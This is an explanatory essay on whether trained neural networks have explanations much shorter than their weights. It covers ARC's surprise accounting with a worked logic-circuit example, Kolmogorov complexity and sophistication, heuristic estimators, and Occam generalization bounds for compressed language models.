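# Whether trained neural networks have explanations much shorter than themselves

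## What counts as an explanation, and shorter than what

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications, additions and similar steps. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Small networks have a few hundred of them, and the largest have trillions. A computer program, not a person, sets their values little by little during training. The trained network may translate, play chess or write software, but its makers usually cannot tell from the weights how it does so.

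Researchers disagree about whether a trained network's weights have a short explanation. A few pages of algorithm might explain a billion weights. The shortest full explanation might instead be about as long as the list of weights, or there might be no briefer way to account for the network than running it. The answer depends largely on what we mean by "explanation" and what we compare its length with.

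### Weights, training and loss

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, includes a network small enough to describe in full. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. It keeps sixteen running values, which start at zero. For each number in the sequence, it multiplies the running values by a 16-by-16 grid of weights, adds the new number times sixteen further weights, and replaces any negative results with zero. After the tenth number, it uses 160 more weights to turn the sixteen values into ten scores, one for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network has 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 weights in total.

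Training starts from more or less random weights. The training program feeds in sequences and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right position a low score. It then works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. After training, the 432-weight network gave the right answer on 95.3% of sequences.

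Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every weight in such a network exactly, repeat every run and change any value midway, but still do not understand the system. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks work inside.) For example, anyone can get the 95.3% figure by running the network on many random sequences and counting. ARC's researchers have worked on this network for a long time, and have not managed to get the figure by reasoning from the 432 numbers with enough accuracy to compete with counting.

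Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, makes the same point about OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 in *Returning to ARC* (2026). We can count how many random mathematics problems of a simple kind the model solves, but nobody can work out that rate from how the model operates. Christiano thinks this sets machine learning apart from mathematics and physics. When an experiment in those fields gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls gathering at one side of the table or a search algorithm working 99% of the time instead of the expected 1%, someone has almost always eventually found an analysis that agrees with it.

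ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that shows the difference between deriving a behaviour and observing it. Everything known about the structure of a function of 100 binary inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would put the average near 1. A purely deductive estimate includes the hundred known outputs but has no reason to connect them with the rest of the 2^100 cases, so it stays at 100/2^100, which is practically zero, until somebody supplies a reason. Here, an explanation means such a reason, given as an account in any language from which the behaviour follows.

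### Four yardsticks

The obvious benchmark for an explanation's length is the network's list of weights. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, less than two kilobytes, and the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an older language model, take up 5.6 trillion bits. The precision is partly a convention (16 bits per weight would halve both figures), so a factor of two is not meaningful in these comparisons. The list of weights is a good benchmark because training the smaller network selects one setting out of the 2^13,824 that the format allows, which takes at most 13,824 yes-or-no choices. In ARC's terms, the number of bits in the weights is an upper bound on the bits of optimisation, meaning how strongly training selected this network from the possible ones. An explanation that needs many more bits than that must include details that training did not separately select.

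One could instead compare the explanation with a table of every input and its output. For a yes-or-no function of 100 binary inputs, the table has 2^100 entries, about 1.3 × 10^30. This comparison makes the question trivial, because a network with 13,824 bits of weights is already some 10^26 times shorter than the table. The table is still useful for illustrating structure. Suppose, in another of ARC's examples, that the output depends only on the first ten inputs. Then 1,024 entries replace the 2^100. If the function gives 1 on 49% of those entries, there may be no reason for the 49%, and one has to check the entries to find it. The fact that only the first ten inputs matter is structure, a respect in which this function differs from a typical random one, while the 1,024 entries are unstructured detail.

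The training data are a third yardstick for an explanation's length, but an unreliable one. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text, much of which leaves no identifiable trace in the model. For the task of finding the second-largest number in a sequence, a random-number generator can supply unlimited training sequences, and one line of code describes them all.

Finally, an explanation's length can be measured by the computing needed to check it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) treat a proof about a network as a computation that bounds the network's worst-case error, and they measure the proof's length by the computing needed to run it. An explanation that takes fewer bits to write down can take more work to get an answer from. For example, a program that tries all 2^100 inputs takes only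 a few lines to write, but it would run for about 40 trillion years on a machine that tries a billion inputs a second.

### One behaviour or all of them

The length of an explanation also depends on how much it has to cover. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a single fact about GPT-3, that "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together in its output. One might reasonably hope to explain this with fewer numbers than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, since the model does much else, but this isn't guaranteed. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, while a regularity in how the grid develops may come from one particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation is then longer than the system that produces the regularity.

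Explaining everything a network does sounds too vague to be a goal, so researchers need a more specific target. In *AlgZoo*, ARC uses the loss, because that is what training optimized. Explaining a network then means deducing its loss, or something close to it such as its accuracy, from its weights. Explanations in this sense come in degrees. Before any analysis, one can deduce that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. This counts as an explanation, but a poor one, because the network's actual accuracy is 95.3%.

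Christiano has since described a broader target in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. For a structured network with a trillion weights, he hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer any typical question about the network. For a very particular question, one that takes *n* bits to specify, he allows that the explanation may need another *n* bits. That seems fair, because someone who can choose among 2^*n* questions can search for one whose answer is a fluke.

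### Why a short description may explain nothing

Mathematicians have a standard measure of how briefly an object can be described, and it can be applied to a network's weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. In symbols, *K*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}, where *U* is a fixed universal computer and |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting argument that fewer than one string in 2^*c* has a program *c* or more bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible settings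 of our 13,824 bits would therefore compress by even ten bits. A trained network is not a typical setting, and much of the dispute is about how far from typical it is.

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for pure noise. A random string needs a long program to reproduce it, even though there is little to know about it beyond the fact that it is random. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) therefore objects that the measure mixes meaningful structure with irreducible randomness.

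Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov himself, separates the two. One describes *x* in two parts. The first part specifies a set *S* of strings that share the structure of *x*, and the second picks *x* out of that set, which takes log₂|*S*| bits. In the version that Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, give, the sophistication of *x* is the smallest *K*(*S*) for which

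*K*(*S*) + log₂|*S*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small allowance. The two parts together must be nearly as short as the best single program, and only the first part counts.

A 1,000-bit string made by writing each of 500 random bits twice has a complexity of about 500 bits. A phrase is enough to describe the set *S* of all strings of doubled bits, and the 500 bits identify the string within *S*. Its sophistication is therefore close to zero. Sophistication is also close to zero for a fully random string, where *S* contains every string of that length, and for a row of ones, where *S* has one member and a short program prints it. For a trained network, *S* would ideally be a family of networks that are alike in everything that matters, with the trained network as a typical member.

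AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shows the problem with both Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. It reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of the games and the training algorithm are short. Together with the random seed, the number that fixes every chance choice during training, they form a short program that reproduces the large network exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small. Its sophistication is almost certainly low too. AlphaZero's training is a short program that uses random numbers, and Aaronson and colleagues show that such programs almost always produce outputs of low sophistication, because *S* can be the set of outputs the program was likely to produce.

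To find out from the short program how often AlphaZero wins after losing its queen, someone would have to repeat the entire training. This would only reproduce the network, which they could have run in the first place. Finzi and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to attribute almost no information to AlphaZero, and they trace the mistake to an unstated assumption that whoever reads the description has unlimited computing power.

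One remedy is to limit how long the program may run. One can define *K*^*t*(*x*) as the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps, and limit sophistication in the same way. The short program that trains AlphaZero is then excluded whenever *t* is less than the number of steps training takes. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* tentatively proposes explaining AlphaZero by the short, slow program together with a longer and faster one, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. ARC admits that it has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands.

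A zip file of a network's weights also fails as an explanation, even though it unpacks quickly. Unpacking it only returns the weights, so the reader understands the network no better than before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this example to argue that explanations are compressions that bring understanding.

### Accounts for people, proofs and heuristic explanations

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation must be one that a person can understand. They also want it to be faithful, meaning that the intermediate values it predicts closely match those inside the network at each layer. An explanation that gets the right outputs by another route does not count. How to rank the explanations that meet these requirements is unsettled, and in *Evaluating explanations* they blame the field's slow progress on the lack of a universal way to evaluate them. ARC considers requiring an explanation that people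 can understand a much higher bar than requiring an explanation of any kind. It expects to write its explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to read.

A formal proof needs no human reader either, and its conclusion is certain. But it has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and assume the worst about each. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes two extremes: checking every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof enormously long, and observing that accuracy is never below 0%, which is valid but useless. In between, bounds tend to get looser as proofs get shorter. ARC thinks this problem is fundamental, because it is very hard to prove that something has *no* structure.

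The digits of π are the standard example. Nobody has proved what fraction of them are 0, but no one has found a pattern that favours any digit, so people treat the digits as random and estimate 1/10. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation: it assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and gives the best estimate on that basis. Unlike a proof's conclusion, this estimate can be revised. The same reasoning gives 1/10 for the decimal expansion of 1/7, until someone points out that the expansion repeats 142857 forever, and the estimate drops to zero. People who study networks already reason this way. When they find the weights through which one part of an image network passes on a signal for curves, they assume that no other part cancels the signal unless someone has found one that does.

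There are three main views on how long such explanations have to be. The first is that networks that generalise beyond their training examples have explanations much shorter than their weights, and short enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The second, held by ARC, is that every network has an explanation no longer than its weights, up to a constant factor, though it may be no shorter and may be unreadable. This view rests on the no-coincidence principle, the claim that any outrageous mathematical coincidence has a reason. The third is that much of a network does not compress, because it consists of separate facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Matolcsi regards these as brute facts that nothing inside the network explains.

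## How surprise accounting measures an explanation in bits

Testing these views requires some way to put a number on an explanation. ARC proposed one in 2024 and named it surprise accounting. It borrows its unit from information theory, where an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The formula is

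total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. The two terms play the same roles as the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits.

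### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one is, and a NOT swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit has eight inputs and two halves of the same shape. In each half, the inputs feed four gates, which feed two more, which feed one. A final gate combines the halves. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT. The arrangement looks random, yet the output is TRUE for every input tried.

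There are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit would give each of them an even chance of producing TRUE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise. With no explanation, the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Three of the four combinations of its two inputs give TRUE, so TRUE should come up 75% of the time. Each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, because the two were equally likely. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

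The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a matching wire in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of these fifteen facts adds one bit to the explanation, which brings its total to 16 bits.

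We can calculate how much surprise the fifteen bits remove by tracking the correlation between matching wires through the circuit. Matching inputs always disagree, so their correlation is −1. The explanation does not yet specify which gates are AND and which are OR, so we treat those choices as random. If two matching gates in the first layer differ in type, their outputs still always disagree. If they have the same type, the correlation averages to zero. On average, the correlation therefore halves to −0.5, and it halves again at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Two unrelated inputs would both be FALSE a quarter of the time. With this correlation, both are FALSE 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 21.9% of the time, so the chance of TRUE rises to 78.125%. The fifteen bits of explanation have removed only slightly more than fifteen bits of surprise, leaving 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17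 bits of surprise and a total of about 107.17 bits.

The last part of the explanation is that wherever one half of the circuit has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, at 1 bit each. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

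| Explanation | Bits it uses up | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The above, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The above, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is a proof, but explanations don't have to be proofs. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

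### When to stop looking

We can't tell from the formula whether a total of 23 bits could go lower. ARC's stopping rule is to compare the total with the bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, because selection alone can create coincidences. Someone who tries a thousand random circuits and keeps the oddest one will probably get a one-in-a-thousand fluke, worth about 10 bits, and no further study of the circuit will turn up a reason for it. ARC calls an explanation that meets this standard a "full understanding".

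Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who made the circuit, chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to get the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. Specifying a circuit of this shape takes 45 yes-or-no choices, one for each of its 15 gates and 30 wires. Once the top half is chosen, the copying fixes the bottom half's 7 gates and 14 wires, which account for 21 choices. The final gate and the match between the two wires that enter it bring the total to 23. The explanation is therefore as long as the optimisation, and about half as long as a full description of the circuit. The other 22 choices are unstructured detail, because the output would be TRUE whatever they were.

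ARC acknowledged that the construction might be accidentally redundant, and it is, by about 4 bits. The gates in a matching pair do not need to be of opposite types. With the NOTs arranged as above, three of the four combinations of types still guarantee TRUE. The argument fails only for two ANDs (or for two ORs, if an odd number of NOTs lies between each of them and the final gate). Specifying that a pair avoids the one bad combination adds log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, whereas specifying that its gates are opposites adds 1 bit. Seven pairs then add 2.9 bits instead of 7, which brings the total to 18.9. It is therefore sensible to stop looking when the total matches the optimisation, but a better explanation may exist if some of the selection went into things that the behaviour didn't need.

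### What this means for length

The weights of the 432-weight network can hold 13,824 bits. If training used all of them, an explanation with a total surprise of 13,824 bits would count as full understanding, even though it would be no shorter than the network.

A lookup table can be an adequate explanation. Suppose coin tosses determine the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a network memorizes them. Without an explanation, the network's perfect score carries 1,000 bits of surprise. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits to specify and leaves no surprise, so the total is still 1,000 bits. This matches the roughly 1,000 bits that training had to supply, so there is nothing further to explain and the table is adequate. If the answers instead follow a rule that the network uses, an explanation that describes the rule can have a lower total, and the table is then no longer adequate.

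Some explanations fail the test because they are too long. One can divide a small network's inputs into regions where the network is linear and check each region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC points out that the total surprise of these checks would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights, so it would not accept the result as full understanding.

### Minimum description length and the Bayesian information criterion

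Statisticians already use scores with two similar parts. The minimum description length principle recommends the model *M* of some data *D* that minimises *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*), the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion is an approximation to the same idea. In bits, and up to a constant factor, it is

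(*k*/2) log₂ *n* + log₂(1/*P*),

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* the number of data points and *P* the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Each parameter costs half of log₂ *n* bits because *n* data points typically determine it to a precision of about 1/√*n*.

Hilton agrees that surprise accounting and minimum description length rest on the same basic idea, but he thinks they solve different problems. Minimum description length is used to choose a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting is used to judge an explanation of an existing model. In the circuit example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each labelled TRUE. The shortest model of that data ignores the inputs and outputs TRUE, which takes almost no bits to describe. This models the data well but doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

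### What to charge for

The figure of 23 bits depends on the prior, meaning how likely we thought each possible circuit was. Hilton's count assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. But there are 16 possible gates with two inputs, since each of the four input combinations can give either output. If all 16 had been equally likely, the fact that the final gate is an OR would add 4 bits instead of 1, and so would each of the seven facts about gate pairs. The other 15 bits would stay the same, for a total of 4 + 28 + 15 = 47. The bits of optimisation would also rise to 47, so the total is only meaningful when compared with an estimate of the optimisation that uses the same prior. Hilton calls his choice of prior somewhat arbitrary. ARC would also like to allow explanations that combine several priors or rely on judgements without a precise prior, and in 2024 Hilton described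 this as an unresolved obstacle to making the method formal.

For trained networks, ARC counts bits of surprise for facts that depend on the weights. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds 1 bit, and finding that two quantities agree to one part in 2^11 adds about 11. Rewriting the network in an exactly equivalent form adds none, because that works whatever the weights are. General theorems also add none, even if they run to a hundred pages, so an explanation's total surprise can be far smaller than the number of bits needed to write it down.

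Deciding whether calculations should add to the total is harder. Suppose someone reads off all 45 choices in the circuit, at one bit each, and then computes the 256 outputs. If only facts about the circuit count, the total is 45 bits, well below the 107 bits we reached by studying the final gate and the NOTs. In the same way, any network would have an explanation about as long as its weights, consisting of the weights and an instruction to run them. ARC's claim that explanations need be no longer than the weights would then be trivially true. ARC avoids this by also counting bits for calculations with surprising results. Getting TRUE 256 times counts as 256 surprises, even for someone who has the circuit diagram. Hilton makes an exception for results that the explanation already covers, so after we see that one half negates the other, checking individual inputs adds no bits.

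This repair makes the number of bits counted for a calculation depend on what one expected before doing it, which is another judgement. The count can also miss information held in the procedure that turns an explanation into an estimate. If the procedure had a built-in option to try every input, choosing that option would take 1 bit and leave no surprise. One could rule this out by fixing the procedure in advance or by adding bits for running time, but ARC's formula has no term for time.

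The second half of the formula is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how many cases to count. The circuit has only 256 inputs, so the surprise can be summed over all of them. But a function of 100 binary inputs would start with 2^100 bits of surprise, and a network that takes real numbers as inputs has infinitely many cases. Counting only the inputs that someone has tested makes the ranking of explanations depend on the number of tests. After 20 tests of the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is longer than the 20 bits of surprise it removes. Only after 54 tests does it have a lower total than the explanation that the final gate is an OR. In its work on small networks, ARC avoids the sum over inputs by explaining a single number, the network's accuracy. The remaining surprise is then how unexpected the true accuracy is, given the estimate and its uncertainty.

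In practice, nobody can confirm in advance that a large network behaves a certain way on every input. Hilton suggests using samples to establish a weaker claim, explaining that claim, and seeing what else the explanation implies. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for the claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

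### Measuring the optimisation in a real training run

Applying the stopping rule to a trained network requires knowing its bits of optimisation, but these cannot be found by counting the choices made in building it. One alternative is to estimate the probability that random weights would have done the same job. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to do this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their prior was the random distribution from which training draws its starting weights, which is less arbitrary than Hilton's prior for his gates.

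Their method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same, and so of the chance that random starting weights would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is about 1.2 billion bits when converted with a base-2 logarithm. The allowed change was an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

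This is more than the weights can hold, since 31 million weights at 32 bits each total just under 1 billion bits. The method probably overestimates the bits because it underestimates the size of the region. The region is very long in a few directions and thin in most others, so measurements in random directions almost always miss the long ones. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close they get to the true figure. The prior may also help push the figure above the ceiling of 32 bits per weight. That ceiling treats every setting as equally likely, whereas a weight far from the usual starting values can carry more than 32 bits of surprise.

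The answer also depends on how much change in behaviour one allows. In tests on Pythia, the region's size was roughly proportional to the allowed change raised to the power *n*/2, where *n* is the number of weights. Allowing a tenth as much change would therefore add about 51 million bits, or 4% of the total.

As expected, the estimated number of bits rises during training. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. By the end of training, this network had a smaller region, and so more bits, than one trained normally. This result, also expected, suggests that networks that generalise better take fewer bits to pick out.

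All this measures how rare one network's particular behaviour is. Training selected only for low loss, and many networks that behave differently might have had an equally low loss, so reaching that loss could take far fewer bits of optimisation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to measuring that number, using a sampling algorithm to estimate how many settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Networks trained in the usual way generalised better than networks picked at random from those that fit the training data, but this advantage shrank as the training set grew. The training method therefore seems to add some selection of its own when data is scarce, but with enough data the rarity of a good fit may account for most of the selection.

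### Attempts to make it precise and automatic

In 2024 ARC planned to have a computer find explanations by minimising total surprise. The computer would start from a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters, such as a statistical model of the network's internal activity. It would then adjust those parameters to lower the total, using gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks. ARC expected to have to do this while the network itself was being trained, so that the explanation could account for how training selected the network, including any hidden backdoors.

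Such a plan needs an exact rule for turning an explanation into an estimate, because the remaining surprise depends on what one expects given the explanation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for properties that any such rule should have. One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true value of 78.

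Their guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that the next proof would probably raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. In symbols, 𝔾(*Y* | Π) is the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and for any smaller set Π′ drawn from Π,

𝔾(𝔾(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = 𝔾(*Y* | Π′).

An estimator could satisfy this equation by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, and still estimate badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring that its errors average zero over a chosen distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with simple predictors. For one basic problem, estimating the average product of a set of correlated, normally distributed variables, they showed that computing an accurate linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting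 all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions. The approach makes the prior explicit as a distribution of problems, which somebody still has to choose.

By January 2026 ARC had become less focused on surprise accounting. ARC still uses it to define full understanding, but now mostly judges an explanation by how accurately it estimates a network's accuracy for a given amount of computing. This standard is easier to work with, more relevant to applications such as estimating the chance of rare failures, and in ARC's view usually easier to achieve than full understanding. Outside ARC, the open-source library *candle-mi 0.1.8* also focuses on the quality of estimates. Its documentation lists agreement rate and mean squared error as the measures in its module for surprise accounting on ARC's small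 networks, and neither counts the bits in the explanation.

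## The view that learned behaviour has short explanations

Supporters of this view point out that networks succeed on inputs they have never seen. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 999. There are a million such sums, and training covers 10,000 of them. If the network then gets nearly all the others right, it can't have stored those answers, because it never saw them. It must have learned a regularity that holds across all the sums, which takes far less space to write down than the million answers it covers. On this view, a trained network is like a long, badly written program that contains a much shorter one.

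### What its defenders claim about length

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah of Anthropic, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. A programmer can understand a program with astronomically many possible inputs because the code doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and Olah hopes that weights can make networks understandable in the same way. Such an explanation would be short compared with a table of every input and output, but Olah doesn't claim that it would be shorter than the weights. "People often want interpretability to provide simple answers, a short explanation," he writes, but he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

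Olah hopes that networks are organised. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) he points out that features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally, often come in families. Image networks have sets of detectors that differ only in the angle or size they respond to, and some language models have neurons for a given word fragment in a given language. He compares such a network to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure. But a database with a simple layout can still hold a huge number of entries. Similarly, a network could be well organised and still have a very long full description.

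Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a stronger claim about size. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) reports circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, "orders of magnitude simpler" than a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for a similarly complex behaviour. The 2022 circuit, from a small language model, has more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Many of the newer circuits take no more than a day to understand fully. However, they come from models that Gao's team trained from scratch to have few connections, so they don't show that ordinary models contain equally small circuits. Gao guesses that the method will extend to ordinary models. Each circuit also covers only one behaviour, and neurons picked at random from the same models are much harder to interpret. Gao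 concedes that fully understanding a network may be impossible.

The most recent and most confident statement of this view is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles.) Claiming that networks are readable is different from claiming that they have short explanations. Describing each of a million neurons in fifteen words would take fifteen million words. That is far less text than billions of weights, but it wouldn't be enough to derive the network's accuracy, which also depends on how strongly the neurons affect one another. Cammarata also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version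 might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars, so an explanation of the larger network would have to cover more.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making full understanding their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move to more immediately useful work, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger conjecture that a whole network has a short explanation, which Olah, Gao and Cammarata do not commit to. The main mathematical support for this conjecture comes from a theorem about generalisation.

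### The Occam bound

The theorem, known as the Occam bound, limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose someone can describe the network in *K* bits, in a language chosen before looking at the data, and the training set has *m* independent random examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*),

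where the test error is the error rate on new examples from the same source.

The proof starts with one network chosen before seeing the data. Its training error is an average over *m* independent examples, so by a standard inequality the chance that this average falls below the true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2*m*ε²). But training uses the data to select a network, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. We therefore divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible networks beforehand, and give a network with a *K*-bit description the share δ × 2^(−*K*). The shares add up to at most δ, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2*m*ε²) equal to a network's share and solving for ε gives the bound, which holds for all networks at once.

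With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, a network with a 20,000-bit description has a gap of at most 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves a sharper bound for networks that make no training errors. Their error on new examples is at most (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*, or 1.4% here. For a network that needs 16,000,000 bits, which is 500,000 weights at 32 bits each, the first formula gives about 2.4. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The first formula gives a bound below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

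So if a network fits its training data and has a short enough description, it will generalise. The optimists' argument needs the reverse, that a network which generalises must have a short description. This doesn't follow, because with enough data an incompressible network can generalise too. For example, the 432 weights of the network from *AlgZoo* take up 13,824 bits, and its training sequences can be generated without limit. With 100 million of them, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.7 percentage points, even if the weights can't be compressed at all.

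### Compressing language models until the bound holds

For years the bound was vacuous for language models because they have so many weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got the first useful figures by exploiting low intrinsic dimension, which means that a network can often learn a task even when training can move its weights only along a few fixed directions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite the example of RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights that could reach 90% of its full performance on a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.7 million, but the 200 numbers describe only a change to a network that had already learned a great deal. Urdshals and colleagues note that it is unclear how the size of this change is related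 to the size of the network.

Lotfi and colleagues applied the idea to the whole of training. They gave the 124 million weights in a version of GPT-2 random starting values and let training change them only within a small random subspace. They also required the change to each grid of weights to have low rank, meaning that it is the product of two much thinner grids. A random seed and the coordinates within the subspace are enough to rebuild the network. The table gives the loss in bits per token (a word or fragment of a word), and lower is better.

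| Version of GPT-2 | Guaranteed loss on new text | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank changes in a subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The model that predicts best has by far the worst guarantee. Ordinary GPT-2's loss of 4.35 bits means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. The most successful compressed version gives it about 1 in 1,500 and often produces ungrammatical text. The compressed model's short description leaves out most of what GPT-2 learned. Ordinary GPT-2 might still have a short description, since nobody can compute the length of its shortest one to rule this out, but its good performance is no evidence that anyone has found such a description.

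The same group later got guarantees for models that write well. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) leaves training unchanged and compresses the finished model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. It uses versions of LLaMA2, a family of models with up to 70 billion weights, at 2 to 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. It also counts tokens rather than documents as training examples, which raises *m* to as much as 1.2 trillion. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the guarantee is narrower than before and covers only new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages. The quantity it limits still had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes.

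These guarantees come more from the amount of data than from compression. Without compression, at 32 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 2.24 trillion bits, or 1.9 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion training tokens. The basic formula gives a non-vacuous bound on an error rate below 2.9 bits per token, so the uncompressed weights already meet that condition. As training sets grow, a good guarantee becomes weaker evidence that a network is compressible.

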